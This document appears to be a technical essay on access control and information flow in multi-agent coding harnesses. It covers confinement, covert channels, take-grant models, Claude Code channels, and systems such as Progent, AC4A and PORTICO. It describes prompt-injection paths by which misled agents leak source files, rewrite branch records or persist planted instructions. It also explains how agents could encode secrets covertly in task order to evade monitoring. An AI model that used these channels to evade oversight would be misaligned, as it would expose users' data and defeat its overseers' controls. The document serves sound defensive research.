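The source files could also leak through the reader. If a web page misleads the reader into asking the editor for a file, and the editor sends the contents, the reader can put them in a web request. The two agents can together send the file to any website, even though the reader has no permission to open it and the editor has no permission to use the network.

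Removing arrows changes what can travel where.

| | Where a web page's text can go | Where the source files' contents can go |
|---|---|---|
| All arrows present | Every worker and the code host | Any website and the approved branch |
| No messages from editor to reader | Every worker and the code host | The approved branch only |
| No messages between them in either direction | The reader and the web | The approved branch only |

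The editor gets its description of the bug from the reader, but the reader can do most of its work without messages from the editor. The division of access described earlier therefore lets the reader's notes reach the editor but allows nothing back. A folder that the reader can write to and the editor can only read does this, provided that no messaging tool also connects them. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, any teammate can message any other by name.

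### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Such a leak is harder for the customer to notice than wrong answers, because it usually leaves no sign.

Lampson listed ways in which the data could get out:

- The program remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next runs it.
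- It writes the data to a file that the owner can read, or sends a message.
- It encodes a few bits of the data in the bill for its services.
- It opens and closes a file in a pattern, and the owner's program detects when the file is locked.
- It varies how hard it works the machine, and the owner's program measures the slowdown.

Lampson called a route such as the last one a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

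Cutting a program off from all others would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered that impractical. He instead proposed transitivity, a rule that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the system must confine the called program too. The editor is confined in that it has no network connection. If it can message the reader, the rule requires the reader to lose its connection too. The reader needs the web, so the editor shouldn't be able to message it.

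Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory between runs. A new sandbox for each test run meets this condition, as long as the tester can't save anything elsewhere.

Even a shared to-do list can be a covert channel. Suppose a worker can claim ten independent tasks in any order. The order it chooses is one of 3,628,800, which is enough to encode almost 22 bits, and twelve such lists could encode a 256-bit key. However, the sender and receiver would need to agree on a code, and a misled agent can often just write the secret in a message, so it makes sense to close the ordinary channels first.

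Hidden coordination is still a concern for larger systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists it among the ways that agents might evade monitoring. It is easier to prevent in a team on one laptop than among agents from several organisations, because the developer controls every worker and can block any channel that the developer knows about.

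### Can a program check for leaks in advance?

The diagram is small enough to check by hand. A larger system may also let its programs create new programs and change one another's rights, so the graph changes as they run.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an access matrix like the one shown earlier for the team. They added commands that check for certain rights and then change the matrix. A right leaks if some series of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. They proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system.

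Their proof uses the access matrix to imitate an arbitrary computer program. A chain of entries represents the program's memory, and the rights in those entries represent the symbols stored there. They wrote the commands so that one particular right leaks exactly when the imitated program reaches its final state. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

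Despite this result, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stress. They also found a restricted class of systems that an algorithm can check, but it was too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in a proof about how hard the systems in that class are to check. If a system can't create new programs or files, an algorithm can always determine whether it is safe, but this may take impractically long.

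A harness designer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing simpler rules for passing on access. The take-grant model, which Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, explains in detail, has four:

- **Take:** a program with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right that the first program holds.
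- **Create:** a program can create a new program or file and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up rights it holds.

An algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread from one program to another, even if programs can create any number of new objects. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, dates the first system with this property to 1976, the year of the undecidability proof. The tradeoff is that the basic model can't express many useful rules, such as letting a program pass on its right to read a file but not its right to change it.

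Without sandboxes, the four workers in effect have the "take" right over one another, because each can read the others' files and often their tokens. Bishop calls a group of programs linked by take or grant rights an "island", and any right one member holds can reach all the others. Putting each worker in a separate sandbox breaks up the island.

### Passing on contents without passing on access

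Information can still spread between agents when a system stops access rights from spreading. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, give the example of two users, Baker and Charlie, who share a mailbox file. Charlie can read a private file that Baker can't. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox at Baker's request, Baker can read the copy without gaining the right to read the original. The copy may be incomplete or wrong, and it won't include later changes to the original, but it may still contain everything Baker wanted.

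Bishop and Snyder extended the take-grant model to cover this. In their version, information can travel along a chain of programs and files if a program performs each read or write. Two adjacent files break the chain, because neither can read from or write to the other. An algorithm can again check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

In the team's graph, the editor can read the source files and write to the reader's mailbox, which the reader can read. The check therefore shows that the contents of the source files can reach the reader. If the editor loses write access to the mailbox, this path no longer exists. A harness could run the check each time it starts a worker or adds a shared folder.

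The check assumes that every program will cooperate in passing information on, so it can find routes that a real agent would rarely use. This assumption is sensible for agents because a stranger may persuade any of them to cooperate. More seriously, the check covers only the channels someone has put in the graph. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

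A harness can also track information as it moves. SEAgent, a system built by Ji and colleagues, labels each agent, tool and database and records how information flows between them. Policies determine which paths it allows, blocks or refers to the user. In the researchers' tests of their own system, no attack succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without SEAgent. The researchers assumed that the tools themselves were trustworthy. A system that monitors tool calls may also miss information that a test leaves in a file for another program to find.

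Surapani and colleagues propose consulting two records before each tool call, a graph of information flow and a record of who delegated access. A website belongs in both because an agent may need permission to use it and may also receive a stranger's instructions from it.

### Channels on a developer's laptop

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged large numbers of messages. On a developer's laptop, some channels between agents are deliberate, and others are side effects of saving time or disk space.

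Claude Code's agent teams keep each worker's mailbox, a file of incoming messages, inside the .claude folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic says Claude Code checks each message's format when it reads the file. This check can't establish who wrote a message, so a process that can write to the file might be able to forge one. If the developer has turned on the command sandbox, it blocks such writes by default but still lets commands read other workers' mailboxes.

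Sending a message can also start work. If the recipient is a stopped teammate, Claude Code can resume it with the message as its next prompt.

**Task lists.** Workers can read a shared list and claim tasks from it, so an agent can also send instructions to others in the text of a task. The list stays on the laptop after the session ends, and a resumed session keeps its tasks. A misled worker could leave an instruction that another worker reads days later. Developers can attach a script that runs whenever an agent creates a task and that can block the task.

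When workers edit a project in separate working copies, called worktrees, all the copies share one .git folder, which contains the project's history and a record of the latest commit on each branch. Claude Code's sandbox lets a worker in a worktree write to this folder because git can't save a commit otherwise. According to Anthropic, the hooks folder and the configuration file inside it stay protected.

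Git runs hooks automatically, and its configuration file can name other programs for it to run. If the editor could change either one, the publisher's next git command might run a program the editor chose, with the publisher's access.

But the branch records remain writable. After the tests pass, a misled editor could point fix-login to a different commit, and the publisher would push code that the tester never ran. The harness can prevent this by recording the ID of the commit the tester ran and having the publisher push that commit. Git calculates the ID from the commit's contents and history, so different code has a different ID.

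Each Claude Code teammate loads standing instructions from the project's CLAUDE.md file when it starts, so one change to that file can affect every worker that starts later, including the publisher. Anthropic warns of the same risk from an agent's saved memory, attached folders and the stored state of scheduled agents. If a stranger's instruction on a web page gets into any of these, the agent can reload it at every start, long after the page has gone. Anthropic expects start-up checks on this material to become more common. The developer can make CLAUDE.md read-only to the workers and review every change to it.

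**Package caches.** Package managers often keep downloaded packages in a shared folder to avoid downloading them again. If test code can change a package there, another worker may install and run the altered version. Some package managers compare a saved package with a recorded fingerprint, which catches the change if the workers can't alter the fingerprint too. Giving each worker its own cache avoids the problem but uses more disk space and repeats downloads. A read-only cache that the harness fills in advance is often a good compromise.

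**Local ports.** A port is a numbered connection point for network programs. If the tester starts a server on one, other workers on the same local network can exchange data with it. Workers can also leave messages for each other in a shared test database. Giving each sandbox its own local network closes these routes, unless the developer connects the sandboxes.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

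Some files are especially dangerous to share because a program acts on their contents automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the most direct case, the attack worked as follows:

1. An attacker added a settings file to a project. The file defined a hook, a command for Claude Code to run automatically.
2. A developer downloaded the project to review a proposed change.
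3. The developer started Claude Code in the project folder, and it read the settings file as it started up.
4. Claude Code ran the attacker's command.
5. Only then did it ask whether the developer trusted the folder.

The developer had only meant to look at some files, but one of them contained a command that the harness was built to run, so the attack didn't need to mislead a model. In the other two flaws, Claude Code similarly processed input from the folder before the developer had agreed to trust it.

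Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's settings. A developer who agrees without checking the settings can still run a harmful hook. Consent applies to a folder whose contents can change, so a worker that can edit the settings might add a hook after the developer has agreed.

Claude Code applies a narrower version of this rule when it brings back a stopped teammate. If the definition came from a project folder, Claude Code restores the teammate's tools and instructions only when the user has trusted that folder itself, not just a parent folder.

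### When a summary earns more trust than its source

Suppose a web page claims that turning off a security check will fix a bug. The reader summarises this as "The fix is to turn off the certificate check" and sends it to the editor. The editor's model might have treated the claim as unreliable if it had read it on a stranger's page, but the summary comes from another agent on the team and leaves out the page's odd wording and the claim's source.

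A subagent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text on its behalf. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than it would trust the text itself, a stranger who misleads the subagent gains influence over the main agent. Anthropic calls this problem trust escalation.

Claude Code labels each message as coming from another session, and its auto-mode classifier reviews the message before delivery. The classifier treats any claim of user approval as untrusted. A worker that has been refused an action may not get round the refusal by passing the request to a teammate. These rules work well against false claims of permission, but they help less with the certificate check, because the claim in the summary is about the bug rather than permission. The label identifies the session that sent the message, but not the web page its content came from.

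People can also bring a stranger's instruction into a trusted channel. After Anthropic's February exercise, staff posted the successful prompt for discussion in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion to notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A harness could label each statement in a summary with its original source and keep the label as workers pass the statement on. A later check could use the label to help determine what the statement may influence. The label would not make the summary accurate, and someone would have to decide how to handle a conclusion that draws on several sources.

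### A reader that can only fill in a form

A stricter design gives the reader's model no tools and limits its output to a few fixed fields. Anthropic notes that subagents can return structured facts instead of raw text. For the bug report, this could work as follows:

1. An ordinary program downloads the report.
2. The reader's model receives the text and fills in a form.
3. Another ordinary program checks that every value is allowed and rejects the form if one isn't.
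4. The editor receives the form but never the report or the reader's comments.

The form might have four fields: one of the project's 300 source files, a line number from 1 to 2,000, one of eight types of error, and whether the report includes a way to reproduce the bug (yes, no or unclear). There are 300 × 2,000 × 8 × 3 = 14.4 million possible forms, so each can carry just under 24 bits, about as much as three characters of plain text. That is too little for a stranger to send the editor a sentence, even with complete control of the reader's output.

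The reader also loses its connection to the web. Even if the editor could still message the reader, the reader would have no tool for forwarding the message.

A misled reader can still put false information in the form. For example, it could report a faulty line in the file that checks passwords when the line is correct. The editor might then waste time on it or damage working code. Repeated forms can also carry more information, up to about 240 bits, or 30 characters, in ten follow-up forms, so the harness should limit how many the reader can send.

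The main drawback is that the editor no longer receives some useful detail. A good bug report often contains an exact error message, steps for reproducing the fault and a suggested fix, and none of these fits the four fields. The reader also can't follow a link to a related report unless the developer has planned for that. Adding a free-text field called "summary" would restore much of this information, but it would also let the stranger's instructions through again.

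Results from another design suggest that strict isolation can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. IsolateGPT gives each tool its own model and uses a central model to plan the work. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. They were comparing it with their own system, and IsolateGPT does not use this kind of form, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a form-filling reader might reduce task completion.

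The form suits narrow, repetitive jobs, such as sorting bug reports by type. For an unusual bug, the developer can read the original report and describe the problem to the editor in their own words. This is safer than pasting the report, because the editor's model might treat the stranger's text as the developer's request.

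## Who decides what a task needs, and when does the access end?

Dividing access among the four workers assumed that the developer knew in advance what fixing a bug would take. A developer can list a fixed program's needs beforehand, but an agent often discovers its needs as it works. Halfway through a fix, the editor may find that the fault is in a shared library outside the folder it can open.

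*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs only to find that email. The email contains a to-do list, which includes summarising the user's recent messages and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent now needs tools for reading mail and posting. One of those messages contains a stranger's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Both the legitimate to-do list and the attack reach the agent in the results of its tool calls.

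A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions, although the term "least privilege" suggests one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two minimal permissions can each be enough for a task even though neither contains the other. For instance, the editor could learn why a test fails by reading a report or by running the test, and someone has to decide which is safer.

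### Four sources of a policy

A policy is the set of rules that determines what an agent may do. It can come from the user, an administrator, a model that reads the request, or records of past runs.

**The user** knows what the task is for but often doesn't know which permissions it needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, expect users to approve broad increases in access so that work can continue, and approval fatigue makes this worse. The permissions services offer can also be too coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an ordinary OAuth permission can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A newer standard can include the amount and the recipient, but each call then needs its own permission, so users again face constant prompts.

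**An administrator** can write careful rules once for many people, but doesn't see the individual task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. A role covers many tasks, so it usually allows more than any one of them needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) say in *MiniScope* that writing policies by hand takes security expertise.

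A model can easily write a new policy for every request, but it may misread the request, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could lead it to ask for too much access. One protection is to set the limits early. The harness in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on access for the agent and its subagents, using a prediction of the task's needs made before any text from the project or its tools is available. A stranger's comment in a source file can't raise that ceiling, but the prediction may miss needs that only appear later.

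Past runs show what agents used, which may differ from what they needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues report that six of them chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so a policy copied from their logs would grant too much access. *SkillScope* (2026) tests whether an action was necessary by replaying the run without it. It confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents), or just under 10%. Logs also omit needs that have not yet arisen, and if a past run included an attack, its log would make the attack look like normal work.

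These sources work better together, because one can limit the effects of another's mistakes. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling on each role's access, a classifier that reads the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier misclassifies a task, the agent still can't exceed its role's ceiling.

### Progent: a model proposes and a solver compares

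In Progent, a policy is a list of rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, and gives the agent a reason so that it can try something else.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, an ordinary program that checks logical statements, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the proposed policy P′ is a narrowing when

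A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a narrowing automatically. If P′ allows even one call that P does not, Progent treats it as an expansion and asks for approval, however many other calls it removes. In the email example, this works as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. After the agent reads the to-do list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
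3. Once the agent has the Slack name, the model limits posts to that account. This is a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once.
4. The agent reads the stranger's instruction. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing an email to the stranger, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

The solver gives the same answer for the to-do list and the attack because both would widen the agent's access, and it cannot determine whether the wider access is justified. The approver decides that, and can be a person, a fixed rule, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything.

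Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of its policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated injections, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful in both cases.

In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from the policies the model wrote, not from the approval step. The first policy alone, without later updates, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A careful approver might reduce it further, and would need to review only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo. As with AgentCap, however, the tests used attacks designed before the defence existed.

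Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the policy, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid choices.

### AC4A and MiniScope: permissions built from a service's structure

A user can judge "read my calendar for July" more easily than a rule about tool arguments. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application arranges its data as a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. A permission allows an action on part of the tree, such as reading July 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application calculates what permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts what the user has granted. If anything remains, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user what is missing.

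How much access the user has to grant depends on how precisely the application describes its calls. If a request covers 1 January to 15 February 2026, the application could ask for those 46 days or round up to two whole months. Rounding up is simpler to program, but the user has to grant 13 days that the agent doesn't need.

In AC4A, users can write permissions by hand, or describe them in ordinary language and review the version a model writes. They also choose what happens when the agent is refused access. The agent can ask for the permission, look for another way, or suggest a permission and wait for approval. In a fourth setting, called YOLO, a model grants whatever is missing. Sharma and Grossman say this last setting provides no security beyond a log. They demonstrate AC4A with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. These examples show how it enforces permissions, but not how many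 attacks it would stop or how many tasks it would disrupt.

MiniScope also starts from a structure that services already have, namely which OAuth permissions contain others. When several sets of permissions would do, MiniScope uses an optimisation program to choose the one with the lowest assigned weight, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Zhu and colleagues object to relying on a model to confine an agent because this lacks rigorous guarantees. Persuasive text can't change an optimisation program's answer, although the answer still depends on the weights that someone assigned.

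### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, elastic least privilege, shows the agent what its access costs. The agent has a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan has an end time, and the agent pays for it by the minute from a budget that refills. Without a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed access)

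In the example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

Suppose an agent that has read public bug reports has to fix a public project. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public project adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and then gives up both permissions, it pays about 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

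These numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works. A language model has no built-in reason to save units, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to prices or would neglect the task to save units.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an agent that follows a stranger's instruction to collect private code and publish it. The budget runs out only after the agent has borrowed access to eight private projects. The ban on the forbidden combination prevents publication by blocking the agent from proposing a change to a public project. A budget is therefore poor protection for secrets that an agent could send out in seconds, and where misuse can't be undone, they recommend a firm ban or approval for each use.

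### PORTICO: access for one step

A policy that is right when an agent receives access can become wrong during the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege throughout a task. A system can authorise every call correctly and still leave an agent with access it has finished using.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that runs between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws such access. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists what the agent can use at the start, what it may request, what ends each grant, and what is always off limits. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to src/api.py and carry it through to src/serialization.py.

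1. **Start.** The agent can use src/api.py, its test file and the command that runs the test. When it tries to read notes/packaging.md, PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
2. **Request.** The agent asks for access to src/serialization.py. PORTICO finds a rule in the contract that covers the request. The agent's explanation can't create a rule or replace one.
3. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles for the file, which are labels that refer to its own records. Each is valid for one task, one file, certain operations and one period of access, called an epoch. The handles appear among the agent's options at its next turn.
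4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles, and PORTICO checks them each time.
5. **Closure.** The tests pass. PORTICO started them itself, so it can trust the result. It ends the epoch and removes the handles from the agent's options. If the model had merely written that the step was complete, the access would have continued.
6. **Attempted reuse.** The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses because the epoch has ended. The model may still have the file's name and the handle in its input, but neither opens the file. Getting access again takes a new event that PORTICO trusts, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the work.

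Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| | PORTICO | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Attempts to reuse access after closure that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes through an old handle that took effect | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

PORTICO rejected all ten reuses, and the comparison system allowed all ten. This follows from the design, because a system that never withdraws access has no reason to refuse an old handle. The test confirms that the mechanism works as intended, and in those ten runs withdrawal didn't prevent the agent from finishing. It doesn't measure how often agents would misuse leftover access unprompted. In six more cases, a live model was told to reuse its old access to change files, alter git data or contact a server, and the results split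 the same way.

In larger tests of 37 controlled tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools. When agents had only their starting access and could not request more, their success rate fell to 21%, so most of these tasks depended on the additional access PORTICO granted.

Agents completed all 14 tasks in the main test on real Python projects under every system. In a further set with other models, agents completed 31 of 42 task-model combinations with PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended access too early or offered no trusted way to renew it, and to models that didn't request access again.

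The controlled tasks were small, and most used one modest open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. People wrote the contracts in advance, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this takes or whether two people would write the same contract. Every action also has to go through PORTICO, so an agent with an ordinary shell needs a sandbox too.

### Taking access back from a team

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the workers it started. Reid and colleagues use the term "orphaned instances" for workers that keep running after someone terminates their supervisor. Suppose the developer stops a lead agent that has begun following a stranger's instructions. Its editor and publisher may be separate processes that still have valid access and are still doing what the misled lead told them.

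*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes that each time a worker makes a request, the system should check the condition of the agents above it as well as the worker's own credentials. Because a worker that reads something malicious may have passed it to the agent that started it, the design can restrict the affected branch in both directions while unrelated branches continue. By default, it refuses a request if it lacks information it needs about an agent's condition. The design is a model on paper, and it depends on another system to detect that an agent has gone wrong.

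Stopping everything below the lead is simple but may stop too much. Suppose the developer has started two leads. Both use the same tester, and lead 1 also uses a reader on a remote server. If the developer withdraws lead 1's access, a rule that stops every worker under it would also stop the tester, which lead 2 still needs. A rule that covers only the laptop would miss the remote reader. *VERA* (2026) instead treats the team as a graph G of who authorised whom. When someone withdraws one link e, the agents that should lose their access are

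reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

This means the agents that have lost their last chain of authorisation, which here are lead 1 and the reader. The tester keeps running because lead 2 still authorises it, though the harness should remove its access to any files that only lead 1 had granted.

Removing a permission does not end an agent's access if another permission covers the same data. In AC4A, if a user grants access to October 2026 and later to the whole of 2026, removing the October permission leaves October readable. A developer who withdraws access should therefore check what the agent can still reach.

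**Actions under way** may finish after the access ends. PORTICO's tests avoided this by handling one request at a time. A system that runs several at once has to check the handle again immediately before each change takes effect. Otherwise, a write approved before the handle closed could still go through. Withdrawing access also doesn't undo completed actions. If the publisher has already pushed a branch, cancelling its login won't remove the branch from the code host.

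**What an agent has read** stays in the model's input after its file access ends. Parkinson and colleagues deal with this by making properties "sticky", so a session that has had access to sensitive data counts as sensitive until the system discards its whole context. In their simulated attack, the agent loses access to the private projects at about minute 110 and tries again at minute 125 to propose a change to a public project. The system refuses because the private code may still be in the model's input.

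Sticky properties also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception. A fresh session helps only if the old session's notes and memory don't carry over. Neither measure stops every leak. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe.

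### Expiry times and active withdrawal

An expiry time ends access even if the harness crashes or nobody remembers to cancel the token, because the service that checks the token refuses it after the deadline. This makes expiry a good remedy for orphaned workers, but the right time is hard to choose. If the tester has ten minutes and the tests take twelve, it loses access two minutes before they finish. If an agent with an hour-long token finishes in six minutes, the token works for another 54.

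Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter time limits for more powerful access. In their example, read access lasts 60 minutes and write access lasts 20. Services don't always offer such short periods. GitHub can issue an app a one-hour token for named projects, but ending access sooner requires cancelling the token or sending requests through a proxy.

Revoking a credential can end access as soon as the tests pass or someone notices an attack. This works only if the revocation notice reaches every program that accepts the credential, and some programs may have stored an earlier approval. A broker makes revocation easier for the publisher because the broker can reject the session's stand-in credential from then on.

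If the harness uses both time limits and early withdrawal, and makes no new grants, borrowed access ends at the latest when its longest remaining time limit runs out, plus any delay in enforcing it. This holds even if every attempt at withdrawal fails. The time limit can be long enough for a slow but normal run, because withdrawal usually ends access sooner.

### What tighter access costs

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals, user burden and delay, as well as by attacks prevented. Even rare refusals add up over a long task. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of the calls an agent needs, and a task takes 50 such calls, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, if refusals are independent. The agent can sometimes find another way, so fewer than 40% of tasks would fail, but many would take longer.

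Agents also tend to ask again after a refusal. Parkinson and colleagues propose deducting more from a budget for repeated requests, which would slow down an attack but also penalise an agent retrying after a temporary fault. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. Their proposal also groups pending requests, so in the simulated attack the owner sees one request for 22 private projects during a job that was only meant to summarise bug reports. This is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts, provided the description comes from the system's records and not from the agent.

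After enough interruptions, the developer will be tempted to accept every expansion in Progent, choose YOLO in AC4A, or write PORTICO contracts that never end a grant. Santos-Grueiro recommends smaller repairs, such as adding the one file a contract missed or adding a trusted event that renews access. Parkinson and colleagues would have the owner review the agent's baseline when a need recurs, but they warn that additions that each seem reasonable can add up to far too much access.

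Workers differ more in the harm that excess access could cause than in the inconvenience of a refusal. The editor has no network connection, so letting it read the whole project would prevent many interruptions at fairly low risk if the project holds no secrets. Letting the publisher push to any branch would avoid an occasional request, but one successful injection could then change the main branch.
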